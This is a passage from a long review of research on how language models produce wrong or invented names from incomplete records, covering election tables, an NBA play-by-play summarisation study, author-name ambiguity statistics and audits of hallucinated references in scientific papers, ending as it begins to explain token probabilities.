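An unclear header can also lead a model to misreport a party's result. In a table on the 2012 by-election in Cardiff South and Penarth, the "±" column recorded the change in each party's vote share since the previous election, which was −11.5 for the Liberal Democrats. Llama 2-13B wrote that the party had won "with a margin of -11.5%". Labour, which was not in the extract, had won the seat. With the header written out, the model had the Liberal Democrats "lose by 11.5% of the vote compared to the previous election". The researchers accepted this as a correction, although it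 still sounds like a losing margin rather than a fall in support.

### Other explanations for the improvement

The repairs clearly changed what the models wrote, but the original defects may not have caused all of the errors that disappeared. The researchers chose the 210 samples because T5 had made mistakes on them, so almost any change to the input could have removed a mistake and was unlikely to make things worse. They did not rewrite the tables that T5 had described correctly, where the same changes might have introduced errors. A useful control would have been to alter the faulty tables without adding information, for instance by renaming a clear header, and count how many errors disappeared anyway.

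This objection is weaker for Llama 2, because the choice of the 40 samples depended on T5's mistakes, and Llama 2-13B had described five of them without error before the repair. But the Llama experiment has a different problem, because the prompt often changed along with the table. For the original tables, the researchers often told the model to write a summary using only the information in the table. For the repaired ones, they often told it to identify each candidate's party and votes and "determine the winner based on the highest number of votes". This instruction directly helps the model avoid the mistake that put Chang and Haslet ahead of their opponents. T5 received no instructions, so its results are better evidence that the tables mattered, even though the researchers chose the samples based on its mistakes.

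The models also left out more after the repairs. Among the 40 samples, outputs that omitted something but contained no errors rose from none to six for T5-base and from four to eight for Llama 2-13B. Omissions can reduce errors, since a model that does not mention a losing candidate cannot get the candidate's name wrong. But they do not account for most of the increase in error-free outputs, because outputs with neither errors nor omissions rose from none to 12 for T5-base and from five to 23 for Llama 2-13B.

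The repairs hardly changed the number of additions. Llama 2-7B made five both before and after, and Llama 2-13B went from seven to five, although the researchers had told the models to use only the information in the table. Most of the additions printed in the paper are dates, such as the day of an election. A model can supply dates and names from parametric memory whether or not the table is tidy.

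A single Name count gives little detail about what went wrong, as the outputs for a table of the 1914 Senate elections show. One cell held "Edwin S. Johnson (Democratic) 48.32% Charles H. Burke (Republican) 44.47%", and Llama 2-7B wrote that Johnson had defeated "Charles H. Dunnigan". After the researchers separated the candidates, the model no longer invented a surname, but it left out Burke's and called the loser "Charles H."

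One author annotated all the outputs, and two other people checked 60 of them. Agreement across all categories was fairly good (kappa 0.62), but the check included only five Name errors, and the annotators agreed on three. T5's Name errors fell from 13 to 3 and from 12 to 2, which is enough to suggest that the repairs reduced wrong names in its output. Llama 2's fell from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 0, which is too little to support any conclusion.

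### Later tests with missing data

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have deleted names from records and counted the names that models wrote in their place. Several similar studies from those years together suggest that missing data is still a problem for models much better than Llama 2.

When the record is complete, wrong names are now rare. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models short sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some of the facts were deliberately false or fictional. According to an automatic judge, the two largest models, with over 100 billion parameters each, added or substituted an incorrect entity (such as a person, place, date or number) in 0.6% to 0.7% of their outputs. The smallest models did so in 2.1% to 4.7%.

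Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, gave models only the highlighted cells from ToTTo tables, and the models sometimes supplied a wrong name when a person's name was missing. One input contained the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn. The human-written sentence names Alma Jodorowsky, whose name was probably in the page title. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, named Maisie Williams, and a version further trained on ToTTo named Colin Hanks. For a role that Mohanlal played in a 1987 Indian film, LLaDA named Sivaji Ganesan, another real film star, and the further-trained version named "Suresh Rajikumar", who appears to be invented.

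The study describes LLaDA's answer for *Kids in Love* as replacing the correct actress, but the input named no actress. An automatic checker made a similar mistake with the 1987 film, rating both sentences as almost certain contradictions of a table that named no actor. In a manual check of 30 outputs per model, 23% of LLaDA's outputs and 40% of the further-trained version's outputs substituted an entity. These rates combine cases where the input lacked the name with cases where the model was given the name and got it wrong. The prompts may also have encouraged the model to guess, because they usually included similar tables with human-written descriptions, and those descriptions may have named actors missing from the tables.

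*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) shows the difference between damaged and absent data more clearly. It examined 1,275 replies from a deployed flight-search assistant. All but 30 contained only rows that the assistant had received. In 25 of the exceptions, the assistant garbled a flight code or dropped or recombined parts of an itinerary within an otherwise real table. In the other five, it had never received the table and made up short ones with flight codes such as UA123 and JL789.

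Extraction tasks show the same weakness. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, had models fill in database fields from news reports of terrorist attacks. When a report lacked the information, most models answered "Not Available" only about a quarter of the time. The answer format also matters. *PhantomFill* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 customer-support tickets with no transcript of the customer's words. When the model had to choose a mood from a fixed list, it chose one in all 20 trials. In a free-text field for a customer quotation, it wrote that no quotation was available. Names usually go into free-text fields, where a model can write that the information is missing, so the fixed-list rate may be a poor predictor of how often models make up names.

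Other studies have removed values from tables but did not measure whether models invented names. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) deleted a cell needed for a calculation and checked the answer. *RADAR* (2025) found that missing values and other faults made leading models markedly worse at data analysis. *Format-Constraint Coupling in Knowledge Graph Construction from Statistical Tables* (2026) masked names before asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract facts. On one set of health statistics, the share of expected facts the model recovered fell from 40% to 2%, but that score does not show what the model wrote instead of the names.

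Hospitals remove names from clinical notes before releasing them for research, so the notes offer a natural test of how missing names affect generated text. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used notes in which a row of underscores replaced each name. Two medical annotators treated every blank as missing information and marked "unsupported names" in summaries written for patients. They found five among 114 errors in 100 summaries by versions of Llama 2 and GPT-4, and 18 among 286 errors in 100 summaries by doctors, who may have known the names from elsewhere. The category includes hospital services and care homes, so the number of invented people is unknown. The study also had no unredacted notes for comparison.

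The low count may be partly due to the kind of text. In the paper's sample note, "Dr. ___" suggests a change to a patient's diabetes medicine. None of the five model-written summaries fills in the name. They refer to "your doctor" or to a primary care doctor or physician, which is all the patient needs. An election report could also say "the Republican candidate", but its readers expect a name.

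## Initials with surnames and the basketball experiment

Unlike an empty cell, "J. Smith" gives a writer most of a name. How much information is missing depends on how many people the abbreviation could stand for. A village council probably has only one J. Smith, but a national list of election candidates may have dozens.

### What an initial leaves open

Let C be the set of people who match the record. They have the printed surname, their first name begins with the printed letter, and they fit the record's other fields, such as a team, a party or a date. If C has one member, the record determines the person. If C has several, a writer who wants a full name has to guess, and the best guess is the most probable member:

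P(best guess is right) = max P(p | record), over all people p in C

If every member is equally probable, this is 1 divided by the number of people in C.

Suppose three people called J. Smith have sat on a council, and 100 votes in its archive are recorded under that name. Joan Smith cast 50 of them, James 30 and Jack 20. A writer who knows these figures and always writes "Joan Smith" is right 50 times out of 100. Language models often choose words at random in proportion to their probabilities. A model that chose among the three names this way, with probabilities matching their shares of the votes, would be right only 38 times out of 100 on average, because 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

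Suppose the data also has a column for party, and that Joan was a Conservative and the two men were Labour. Only Joan fits the 50 Conservative votes. For the 50 Labour votes, the best guess is James, which is right 30 times, so the total number of correct guesses rises to 80. Dates might also distinguish the two men.

A model that has less information than this writer will usually do worse. If its training data contains nothing about the council but a lot about Jacqui Smith, a former British Home Secretary, it may write "Jacqui Smith" in all 100 rows and be wrong every time, including in the 50 rows that only Joan fits.

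A wrong expansion can therefore result from information missing from the record or from the model. In the 2024–25 season the Oklahoma City Thunder had both a Jalen Williams and a Jaylin Williams. Both appear as "J. Williams" in a log that shortens first names, and the team column does not separate them. Neither knowledge of basketball nor a squad list would show which of them took a rebound. Houston had only one C. Whitmore, so anyone with a squad list can expand that name with certainty, and supplying the list to a model would help. A model that gets the name wrong either had not learned the squad or did not use what it had learned.

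### How often people share a surname and an initial

The best measurements of this ambiguity come from research on author-name disambiguation, which tries to work out who wrote what when a database lists only names like "Smith, J." The problem can be modest in a small country. Aksnes (2008), in *When different persons have an identical author name. How frequent are homonyms?*, examined all of Norway's research staff, more than 30,000 people, and found that 14% shared their author name with at least one other person.

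Larger and more international collections are much more ambiguous. Fegley and Torvik (2013), in *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?*, used data in which an algorithm had already separated authors with the same name. The biomedical papers that the PubMed database lists for 2003 to 2007 had 3.17 million authors but only 1.56 million different combinations of surname and first initial. Kim and Diesner (2015), in *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks*, also distinguished authors with the same name, in papers from 2012 in several fields. They used full names, co-authors, affiliations and email addresses, and checked doubtful cases by hand.

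These counts give a rough estimate of the chance defined above. If every person in the collection is equally likely to be the one in the record, the best guess for each abbreviated name is right for exactly one of the people who share it. The overall chance is then the number of different abbreviated names divided by the number of people.

| Collection | People | Different names (surname and first initial) | Chance that the best guess is right |
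|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, 2003–2007 | 3.17 million | 1.56 million | 49% |
| US patents, 2003–2007 | 468,697 | 258,221 | 55% |
| Nanoscience, 2012 | 25,535 | 17,553 | 69% |
| Computer science, 2012 | 15,932 | 12,646 | 79% |
| Neuroscience, 2012 | 27,281 | 24,163 | 89% |

The last column shows the chance of picking the right person. The chance of printing the right first name is somewhat higher, because two people who share an initial sometimes share the whole first name. Using all initials, including middle ones, gives 2.18 million different names in PubMed and raises the chance of picking the right person to 69%.

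Individual names can differ greatly from the averages. Fegley and Torvik note that typically several people, but sometimes thousands, share an ambiguous name. Using a first initial and surname misidentified 18% of authors in the neuroscience data and 39% in the nanoscience data, where the error was almost always to merge an author with somebody else. Kim and Diesner found that most of the misidentified authors had Asian names, because both the surnames and the initials are common.

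Harzing (2026), in *The myth of the academic superstar*, describes a ranking of highly cited researchers, published by the data company Clarivate, in which "Y Wang" appears to produce 40 papers a day for ten years because the entry combines a great many people. Of the 100 most productive names in the ranking, 92 are Chinese in origin, six Korean and two Indian. Common European and English names have the same problem to a lesser degree, with M Schmidt in 1,668th place and J Smith in 1,738th. Even a full first name does not always distinguish people. In earlier research, Harzing found a "Yang Wang" at Fudan University who apparently belonged to the departments of neurosurgery, urology and macromolecular science, among others.

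Milojević (2013) gives a much lower estimate in *Accuracy of simple, initials-based methods for author name disambiguation*. She simulated authors in five disciplines and found that a surname and first initial misidentified only 2.5% in mathematics and 6.1% in astronomy. The size of the collections does not explain the gap, since the simulated astronomers outnumber the real nanoscientists. The way the simulation assigned names is a more likely reason. Milojević applied surname frequencies from astronomy journals to all five disciplines and gave each author an initial according to how common the letter was overall. Real initials are not independent of surnames, and the mix of surnames varies between fields. The figures from real names are therefore a better guide to an international table, although the simulation may be about right for a field where few people have very common surnames.

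Milojević adds that the size of the collection matters as well as the surname. In a database of thousands of papers, "Smith, C" and "Smith, CM" are probably different people, while "Zywietz, C" and "Zywietz, CM" are probably the same person. In a journal issue with 20 articles, even the two Smiths are probably the same person.

Restoring first names can remove most of the ambiguity. Kim and Kim (2020), in *Effect of forename string on author name disambiguation*, grouped papers by identical author name and measured precision, the average share of a group that belongs to the same author. In one very ambiguous collection of about 5,000 names, precision was below 0.1 when every first name was an initial and 0.94 when first names were complete. The first six letters of the first name worked nearly as well as the whole first name. With initials only, programs that also compared co-authors, titles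 and journals reached a precision of about 0.6 to 0.7. In two other collections, full first names made little difference because researchers had built those collections from people who share a full name.

A basketball log is at the easy end of this range. About two dozen people play in a game, the log shows which team each belongs to, and cases like the two Williamses are rare. If a model were given both squad lists and used them, initials alone would cause very few wrong names.

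### The design of the basketball experiment

Sundararajan and colleagues presented their basketball study in October 2025. They collected the logs of all NBA games from December 2024 and January 2025 and divided the games into four groups by final margin, from three points or fewer to 20 or more. They drew 30 games at random from across the groups and prepared each one in three formats.

- The raw log keeps Basketball Reference's descriptions, with initials and surnames, in one column for each team.
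- The row format has full names and splits each play into separate fields, in a table with 13 columns.
- The JSON format contains much the same information, but groups it under labels within each play, so that "LeBron James" appears as the primary player under "players".

Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B from July 2024 and Qwen2.5-72B from September 2024, each wrote one summary of every game from every format, 180 in all. The researchers set the temperature to zero so that the models always chose the most probable next token. They sensibly chose models released before the season began, so that neither could have been trained on reports of the games, but this also meant that whatever the models had learned about squads was out of date.

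The annotators marked 3,312 errors. Llama's summaries averaged 408 words and Qwen's 505, so the study reports errors per 100 words:

| Input | Length in tokens | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | about 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Rows | about 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000 to 80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Compared with the raw log, JSON reduced the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen, and rows reduced it by slightly more than half. For each model, the best summary written from a raw log had a higher error rate than the worst one written from JSON. JSON led to fewer errors even though the JSON version of a game is five or six times as long as the log. The two models differed significantly only on the raw log, where Llama made more errors.

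Both models are more than two years old, and newer ones would probably make far fewer errors in every format. The study shows that format mattered a great deal for these two models on this task, but the size of the effect may be quite different today.

### Wrong names in the summaries

Across all three formats, Llama made 0.66 Name errors per 100 words and Qwen made 0.80. That is roughly 240 errors for Llama and 360 for Qwen, or a little under a fifth of all the errors in the study. Llama's summaries averaged 2.7 Name errors each and Qwen's averaged 4.0, including errors in the names of teams and places. Thomson and colleagues found an average of 0.25 in human-written summaries.

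To test whether the format affected these errors, Sundararajan and colleagues used an analysis of variance. This method takes the variation in error rates among the 180 summaries and divides it into parts associated with the format, with the model, with particular combinations of the two, and a remainder that none of these explains. Each part is a sum of squares (SS), that is, a total of squared differences from an average. For Name errors the format has a sum of squares of 23.15, the model 0.78 and the combination 0.22. The remainder, which follows from the other published figures, is about 27.4. The study's measure of the size of the effect is partial eta squared:

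partial η² = SS(format) / (SS(format) + SS(remainder)) = 23.15 / (23.15 + 27.4) ≈ 0.458

The effect is large and highly significant. The format explains 45% of all the variance in name errors (23.15 out of about 51.5). Partial eta squared is slightly higher, at 0.458, because its denominator leaves out the variance associated with the model and its combination with the format. The two figures are close only because the choice of model made little difference to name errors. For number errors, where Llama did much worse than Qwen, partial eta squared is 0.398 but the format explains only 31% of all the variance.

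The paper's abstract makes this mistake with the total error rate when it interprets a partial eta squared of 0.813 as meaning that input structure accounts for over 80% of the variance. Although the format explains 45% of the variance in Name errors, it did not necessarily cause 45% of the wrong names. The 45% figure also depends on which formats the researchers chose to compare, and would probably have been much smaller without the raw log.

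The paper describes the test as a repeated-measures analysis, which accounts for each game appearing six times. But the published figures for Name errors match an ordinary analysis that treats the 180 summaries as unrelated. The effect is so large that a correct repeated-measures analysis would almost certainly lead to the same conclusion.

The number of wrong names each format produced would be more useful than a share of variance, but the paper shows it only in a bar chart. The sums of squares allow an estimate. Each format has 60 summaries, so the squared distances of the three format averages from the overall average of about 0.73 must add up to 23.15 / 60, or 0.386. If the raw log led to the most Name errors, as it did for errors in total, and the other two formats were about equal, the raw log had about 1.2 Name errors per 100 words and the structured formats about 0.5. Assuming a moderate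 difference between rows and JSON hardly changes these estimates. A 450-word summary would then contain five or six Name errors when the model worked from the raw log, and about two when it worked from a version with full names.

The paper's account of Context errors, such as Christian Wood, is inconsistent. Its text reports them only for Qwen working from the raw log, but its table of rates gives 0.10 per 100 words for Llama and 0.19 for Qwen. Llama's rate amounts to nearly 40 errors, too many to result from rounding. The sums of squares for Context errors fit a pattern in which neither model made any with the structured formats, while on the raw log Llama made about 0.3 per 100 words and Qwen about 0.6. So the errors were probably confined to the raw log, as the text says, but Llama made them too.

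### Whether the initials were to blame

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that one cause of the name and context errors is the log's use of initials with surnames, "which can lead the model to produce incorrect player names". They consider the log's merged fields (its lack of atomic values) more important. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment cannot separate them, because the raw log had both initials and merged fields, while both structured formats had full names and separate fields.

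Several other things changed at the same time. In the raw log, a player's team has to be inferred from the column the description is in, and some columns have no proper header. The row format gives the team's name and the period on every line. The log marks the period only where a new one starts, so repeating it could help a model avoid crediting a player who was on the bench. Each player's full name usually appears twice per play in the structured formats, once in its own field and once in the description. The researchers also adjusted the prompt for each format after several trials, although, judging by the published version, only the paragraph describing the data differed.

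The comparison between rows and JSON shows that something other than initials matters. Both formats have full names, yet Llama's total error rate fell by about a third from one to the other and Qwen's by about a quarter. If the estimate above is right, the structured formats still produced about 40% as many Name errors as the raw log, and initials cannot explain any of those. At most, initials could explain the rest of the raw log's Name errors and the Context errors, but merged fields and other differences between the formats could also explain them.

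The errors printed in the paper also fit the explanation poorly. If the only problem were ambiguous initials, the typical error would be the right surname with the wrong first name, such as "Carl Whitmore" or "Frank VanVleet", but none of the printed examples looks like this.

| Input | Name in the summary | Correct player | Same first initial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Frank Ntilikina | Fred VanVleet | Yes |
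| Raw log | Christian Wood | Cam Whitmore | Yes |
| Raw log | Jalen Green | Cam Whitmore | No |
| Raw log | Bogdanovic | (De'Andre) Hunter | No |
| Rows | Deandre Ayton | Deni Avdija | Yes |
| Rows | Max Christie | Christian Koloko | No |

The model had the surname in its input, as part of "F. VanVleet", but wrote "Ntilikina" instead. It could not have arrived at that name by choosing the wrong person from a list of players called VanVleet.

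The initial could still have contributed in another way. A model can copy "Fred VanVleet" word by word, but from "F. VanVleet" it has to recall the first name, and a wrong one such as "Frank" makes a different surname more probable. The abbreviation could therefore cause errors by interrupting the copying, even though only one player fits it. The two errors that keep the first letter fit this explanation.

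These two examples are weak evidence, however, because they were picked as illustrations and both come from the same summary of one game. The letter could match by coincidence, or the model could have chosen the name for another reason. Wood, for instance, played for Houston from 2020 to 2022, so a model that had memorised an old squad might have named him whatever the log looked like.

The Ayton example is a reason not to read much into the matching letters. Qwen was working from rows, which gave Avdija's full name, and it still chose a player with the same initials. Similar names can evidently be confused even when the input isn't abbreviated. The annotators marked this as a Name error, not a Context error, which suggests that Ayton played in the game and his name was elsewhere in the table. If so, Qwen misattributed a name, and it probably did the same with Jalen Green, who appears in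 the log for the Houston game.

In another example, both models credited LeBron James with baskets that his teammate Dalton Knecht had scored. The paper describes this as an occasional bias towards well-known players and does not specify which format the models were using. The use of an initial seems an unlikely explanation here too, since "D. Knecht" does not resemble "LeBron James" and Knecht was the only player with that surname in the game.

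Two more versions of the data would settle most of the question. The first is the raw log with full names in place of the initials and nothing else changed. If this removed most of the wrong names, the initials were the main problem, and if it removed few, the merged fields or the other differences mattered more. The second is the row format with initials in every column, including the description, which would show whether separate fields help prevent wrong names even when the names are shortened. Testing both versions with the same 30 games and two models would require 120 more summaries. Annotating one took between 30 and 60 minutes, so annotating them all would take 60 to 120 hours, which may be why nobody appears to have published this test.

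Counting right and wrong first names separately from surnames would also help. The annotators had no reason to mark a correct guess such as "LeBron James" for "L. James", so readers cannot tell from the published counts how often the models expanded an initial, or how often the expansion was wrong.

### Follow-up work

Sundararajan and colleagues planned to extend the study to ice hockey logs to find out which features of the data reduce errors in more than one sport. They also planned to develop a language model that would check individual claims against the log. Neither project appears to have been published by December 2026. Their 2026 poster repeats the basketball results without new data.

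Another group tested newer models on ice hockey data. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) reports average errors per output, as judged by GPT-5.1. GPT-4.1 made 0.01 incorrect claims and 0.36 that the judge could not check against the data. The figures were 0.07 and 0.54 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.73 and 0.58 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The larger models rarely contradicted the data but often added to it.

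These figures do not show whether initials cause wrong names, because the study had no separate category for names and did not compare abbreviated names with full ones. Its categories would also make guessed first names hard to find. A judge that sees only "A. Rajahuhta" in the data cannot tell whether "Annina Rajahuhta" is right, so it might mark both correct and wrong first names as not checkable, or accept both.

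## Guessed first names in reference lists

An entry in a paper's reference list is also a record, with fields for the authors, title, journal or conference, and year, and often page numbers and a DOI (a permanent identifier for the publication). Many medical journals shorten an author's name to "Leviathan Y", while the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) asks for "Yaniv Leviathan". A language model that has only the initial must look up, recall or guess the first name, as with the basketball log.

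Initials are less ambiguous in a reference list than in a list of candidates, because the paper's title normally identifies the person. Several researchers may be called Y. Leviathan, but only one wrote "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding", and the paper gives the full name. A wrong first name therefore usually means that nobody checked the paper.

If a researcher asks a model to complete a reference from a title and "Leviathan et al.", the model has no initials to expand for the co-authors, so any wrong names it adds are invented or imported from elsewhere. If the researcher supplies only a topic, the model may make up the whole reference. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write 108,000 references on computer-science topics from memory. When asked for 15 at a time, the models got the authors right in 3% to 13%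 of the references and the title right in 11% to 40%.

The author field was wrong in 89% of references in APA and Vancouver style, which shorten first names, and in 89% in MLA and Chicago style, which print them in full. Wrong first names alone therefore probably caused few of these errors, although the checking program may have ignored first names in every style.

### False references at NeurIPS 2025

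*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, counts a real reference as hallucinated if a model has altered it by "extrapolating a first name from an initial", by adding or dropping authors, or by paraphrasing the title. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and published 100 references that a person had confirmed as false.

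Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, repeats this description and quotes a possible explanation from the NeurIPS board. The board said, as an example, that authors may have given a model a partial description of a reference and asked for BibTeX, a format many scientists use to store references. It did not report tracing any of the errors.

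Neither source gives a number for guessed first names. Each of the 100 references has a comment explaining what is wrong, and none of the comments mentions an expanded initial. Most of the references match no real paper. About a dozen attach wrong authors to the title of a real one, including these:

- "John Doe and Jane Smith" appear as the authors of WebVoyager, a paper on web-browsing agents.
- A reference to MuSR, a test of reasoning, leaves out two authors and adds Kyle Richardson.
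- DeepFM, a method for predicting clicks on adverts, is credited to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who wrote a different paper for the conference named in the reference.
- A paper on training neural networks keeps its first author, K. A. Sankararaman, but has four fabricated co-authors.

Two further references, both in the same NeurIPS paper, list the authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Like the missing mascots in the *Columbus Dispatch*, these gaps are visible, yet they got through peer review.

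Two of the 100 references look like guessed expansions of an author's initial. One credits the speculative decoding paper to "Yair Leviathan", and the other names "Bernd Kerbl" instead of Bernhard Kerbl, the first author of a well-known paper on rendering 3D scenes. Both have the right surname and initial but the wrong first name and co-authors. Someone may have given a model "Y. Leviathan et al." and asked for the full reference. In its comments, GPTZero counts Kerbl as a matching author but Leviathan only as a matching surname.

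When a wrong first name has the right initial, that does not prove the model was given the initial. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of computing-education papers that is due to be presented in February 2027, reproduce a reference that credits "Stuart MacNeil" and two others with a paper written by three different people. They think the name is a garbled version of a well-known researcher's, presumably Stephen MacNeil's. He did not write the cited paper, so a correct reference to it could not have supplied the "S." The model may have recalled the surname and the wrong first name together.

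GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings. Goldman reports that ICLR, another machine-learning conference, has hired the company to check submissions. The 100 published cases are easy to verify, but GPTZero's claims about its software are less certain. The company says its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed references. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2,500 references they had falsified and 467 false ones from real manuscripts, and it caught 72% of each. They weren't neutral either, because they were promoting their own checker.

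### How studies classify author errors

A study can count guessed first names only if its method detects them, and most methods were designed to find larger errors. *CiteAudit* classifies author errors in the most detail. Shi and colleagues made its false references by adding authors, deleting them, altering individual names (for example, by swapping first name and surname) or replacing the whole list.

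In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from the language-processing conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP for references whose titles had no close match in several databases. They then checked the suspicious ones by hand and found at least one false reference in 295 papers, 275 of them from 2025. They did not classify author errors separately.

Denny and colleagues adapted their classes from *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026), which describes an automatic checker. The checker treats any added or missing author as a hallucination, but accepts some differences in the form of a first name as explainable variants.

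| Study | Author errors it distinguishes | What happens to a wrong first name in an otherwise correct reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Added author, deleted author, altered name, fabricated list | Fits "altered name", but has no class of its own |
| Sakai and colleagues | None | Missed, because the title matches |
| Denny and colleagues | One class for additions, deletions, reordering and possible fabrication | Probably missed, because the first screening relies mainly on surnames |
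| Li and colleagues | Added or missing author, acceptable name variant | May pass as a variant |

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, count only works that do not exist and "substantial author-list mismatches", so they would also leave out a single wrong first name. These choices are reasonable for finding fabricated sources, since a reader can still locate a paper by "Yair Leviathan" from its title. But low counts in such studies are no evidence that guessed first names are rare.

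### Faulty databases and human error

Denny and colleagues show how many apparent author errors have an ordinary explanation. They took 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021 and linked 39,620 of them to publications in the ACM's database. A program flagged references whose authors overlapped too little with the database entry. After the researchers removed false matches, 828 remained to classify by hand:

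| Finding | References |
|---|---|
| ACM's data differed from the reference as printed, which was correct | 229 |
| Author-field error | 225 |
| Acceptable variant of a real reference | 188 |
| Committee or working-group report, cited in varying forms | 150 |
| Typo or other apparent human error | 22 |
| Unusual substitute for "et al." | 14 |

The largest group is database errors. In some cases the ACM's copy of a reference omitted "et al.", so a complete citation looked like one with missing authors. In another, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". A checker that relied on the database would have attributed both errors to the paper's authors or to a language model.

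Most of the 225 author-field errors were deletions. One reference lists Krueger, Santander, Weimer and Leach but omits Huang and Liu, who come between Krueger and Santander in the correct list. Either a model or a person copying a long list by hand could make this error. Li and colleagues' scheme would class all 225 errors as hallucinations, but Denny and colleagues required verifiably fabricated information. Across the whole audit, they confirmed only 30 hallucinated references, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen of these references were entirely made up. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some fabricated author names, so at most 17 of the 225 author-field errors met the stricter definition.

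Researchers can also copy a false reference from a database in good faith. Sakai and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar had dropped the first author, Alex Ray, from a report on safe exploration in machine learning. Google Scholar's entry for the same report had a wrong identification number, which spread to hundreds of later citations. Google Scholar also listed a nonexistent paper by "Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar, and Lin Yang", which published papers cite. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a false reference does not prove that the person citing it used AI. A language model may still have produced the original entry, even if people or reference-management software made every later copy.

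An author may publish under a nickname or change their name after a paper appears, so an old reference and a current database can disagree even though each was correct when written. If the database has only "Y. Leviathan", a checker can't tell whether the first name is Yair or Yaniv.

Some patterns point more clearly to fabrication. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of references in 50 survey papers about AI, separates 13 likely fabricated references from 41 errors in the details of real ones. In one survey, the two invented co-authors listed for a real paper also appeared in a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A faulty database entry would be unlikely to put the same two names on unrelated papers.

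### Completing references with web search

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*) ran the experiment closest to the situation that the NeurIPS board described. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers, adding "et al." if there were three or more authors, and asked for a BibTeX entry. All three models could search the web.

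The first author's surname was correct in 90.7% of the 2,793 entries, although the prompt had supplied it. All the surnames were correct in 79.6% of entries. This share was 68.2% for recent papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and 87.4% for popular older ones.

The gap between 90.7% and 79.6% consists of 310 entries in which the first surname was right but the full set was not. Most of these had shortened author lists (33%) or differed only in details such as accents or surname prefixes (27%). The rest had substituted authors (23%) or extra ones (17%), which together affected about 4% of all entries.

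Rao and Callison-Burch did not score first names, so they would have counted an entry with "Yair Leviathan" as correct. Their prompts also used each name as it appeared in the database OpenAlex, without reducing it to an initial. No study appears to report how often models write a wrong first name when given the initial, either in references or in the basketball and election data. Researchers could easily measure this for references by giving models entries with initials, asking for full names with and without web search, and comparing the answers with the published papers. They would need to count correct expansions as well as wrong ones.

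### Who receives false credit

Two large audits from 2026 measure how many references cite papers that don't exist. One, a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, checked about 97 million references in biomedical papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The letter, as quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, defines a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. The audit does not appear to examine which authors the references credit.

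In their audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Formatting faults or gaps in the databases had always made some titles impossible to find, so they treated only the increase since late 2022 as hallucination. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, projecting the last months of the year from the trend.

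They also looked up the listed authors in the data from the preprint server arXiv. Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than names in comparable real references to match a researcher's publication record, which suggests that many were invented. When a name matched, the researcher had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in the real references. The share of male names was 6.4 percentage points higher.

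These differences may be partly due to how the audit identified people. Zhao and colleagues matched each name to papers on related subjects, a method that cannot distinguish two researchers who share a name and a field. If common names appear more often in made-up author lists than in real ones, some of the apparently prolific researchers may be several people combined.

The analysis also reveals little about guessed first names, because a reference with a real title counts as genuine even if every first name is wrong. According to their supplement, Zhao and colleagues also excluded authors listed only by initials when looking up who received credit. The figures therefore describe names attached to papers that do not exist. A wrongly expanded initial in a reference to a real paper could take credit from its author, or give it to a namesake, without changing the figures.

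## How a model comes to write a name it was not given

The text a language model is writing may call for a full name when the prompt contains only part of one, such as "C. Whitmore" in a game log or "Y. Leviathan" in a reference list. The model can keep the initial or supply a first name from parametric memory. If the name field is blank, even more of any name it writes has to come from memory.

Wording that is faithful to the data is often less probable. After "a buzzer-beater by", almost every likely continuation is a name, and sports reports usually introduce a player by first name and surname. A model that has learned to write like a sports reporter will therefore tend to give "C." a low probability, even when the data gives only that initial.

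### How copying and recall compete

To choose a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(score of the token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

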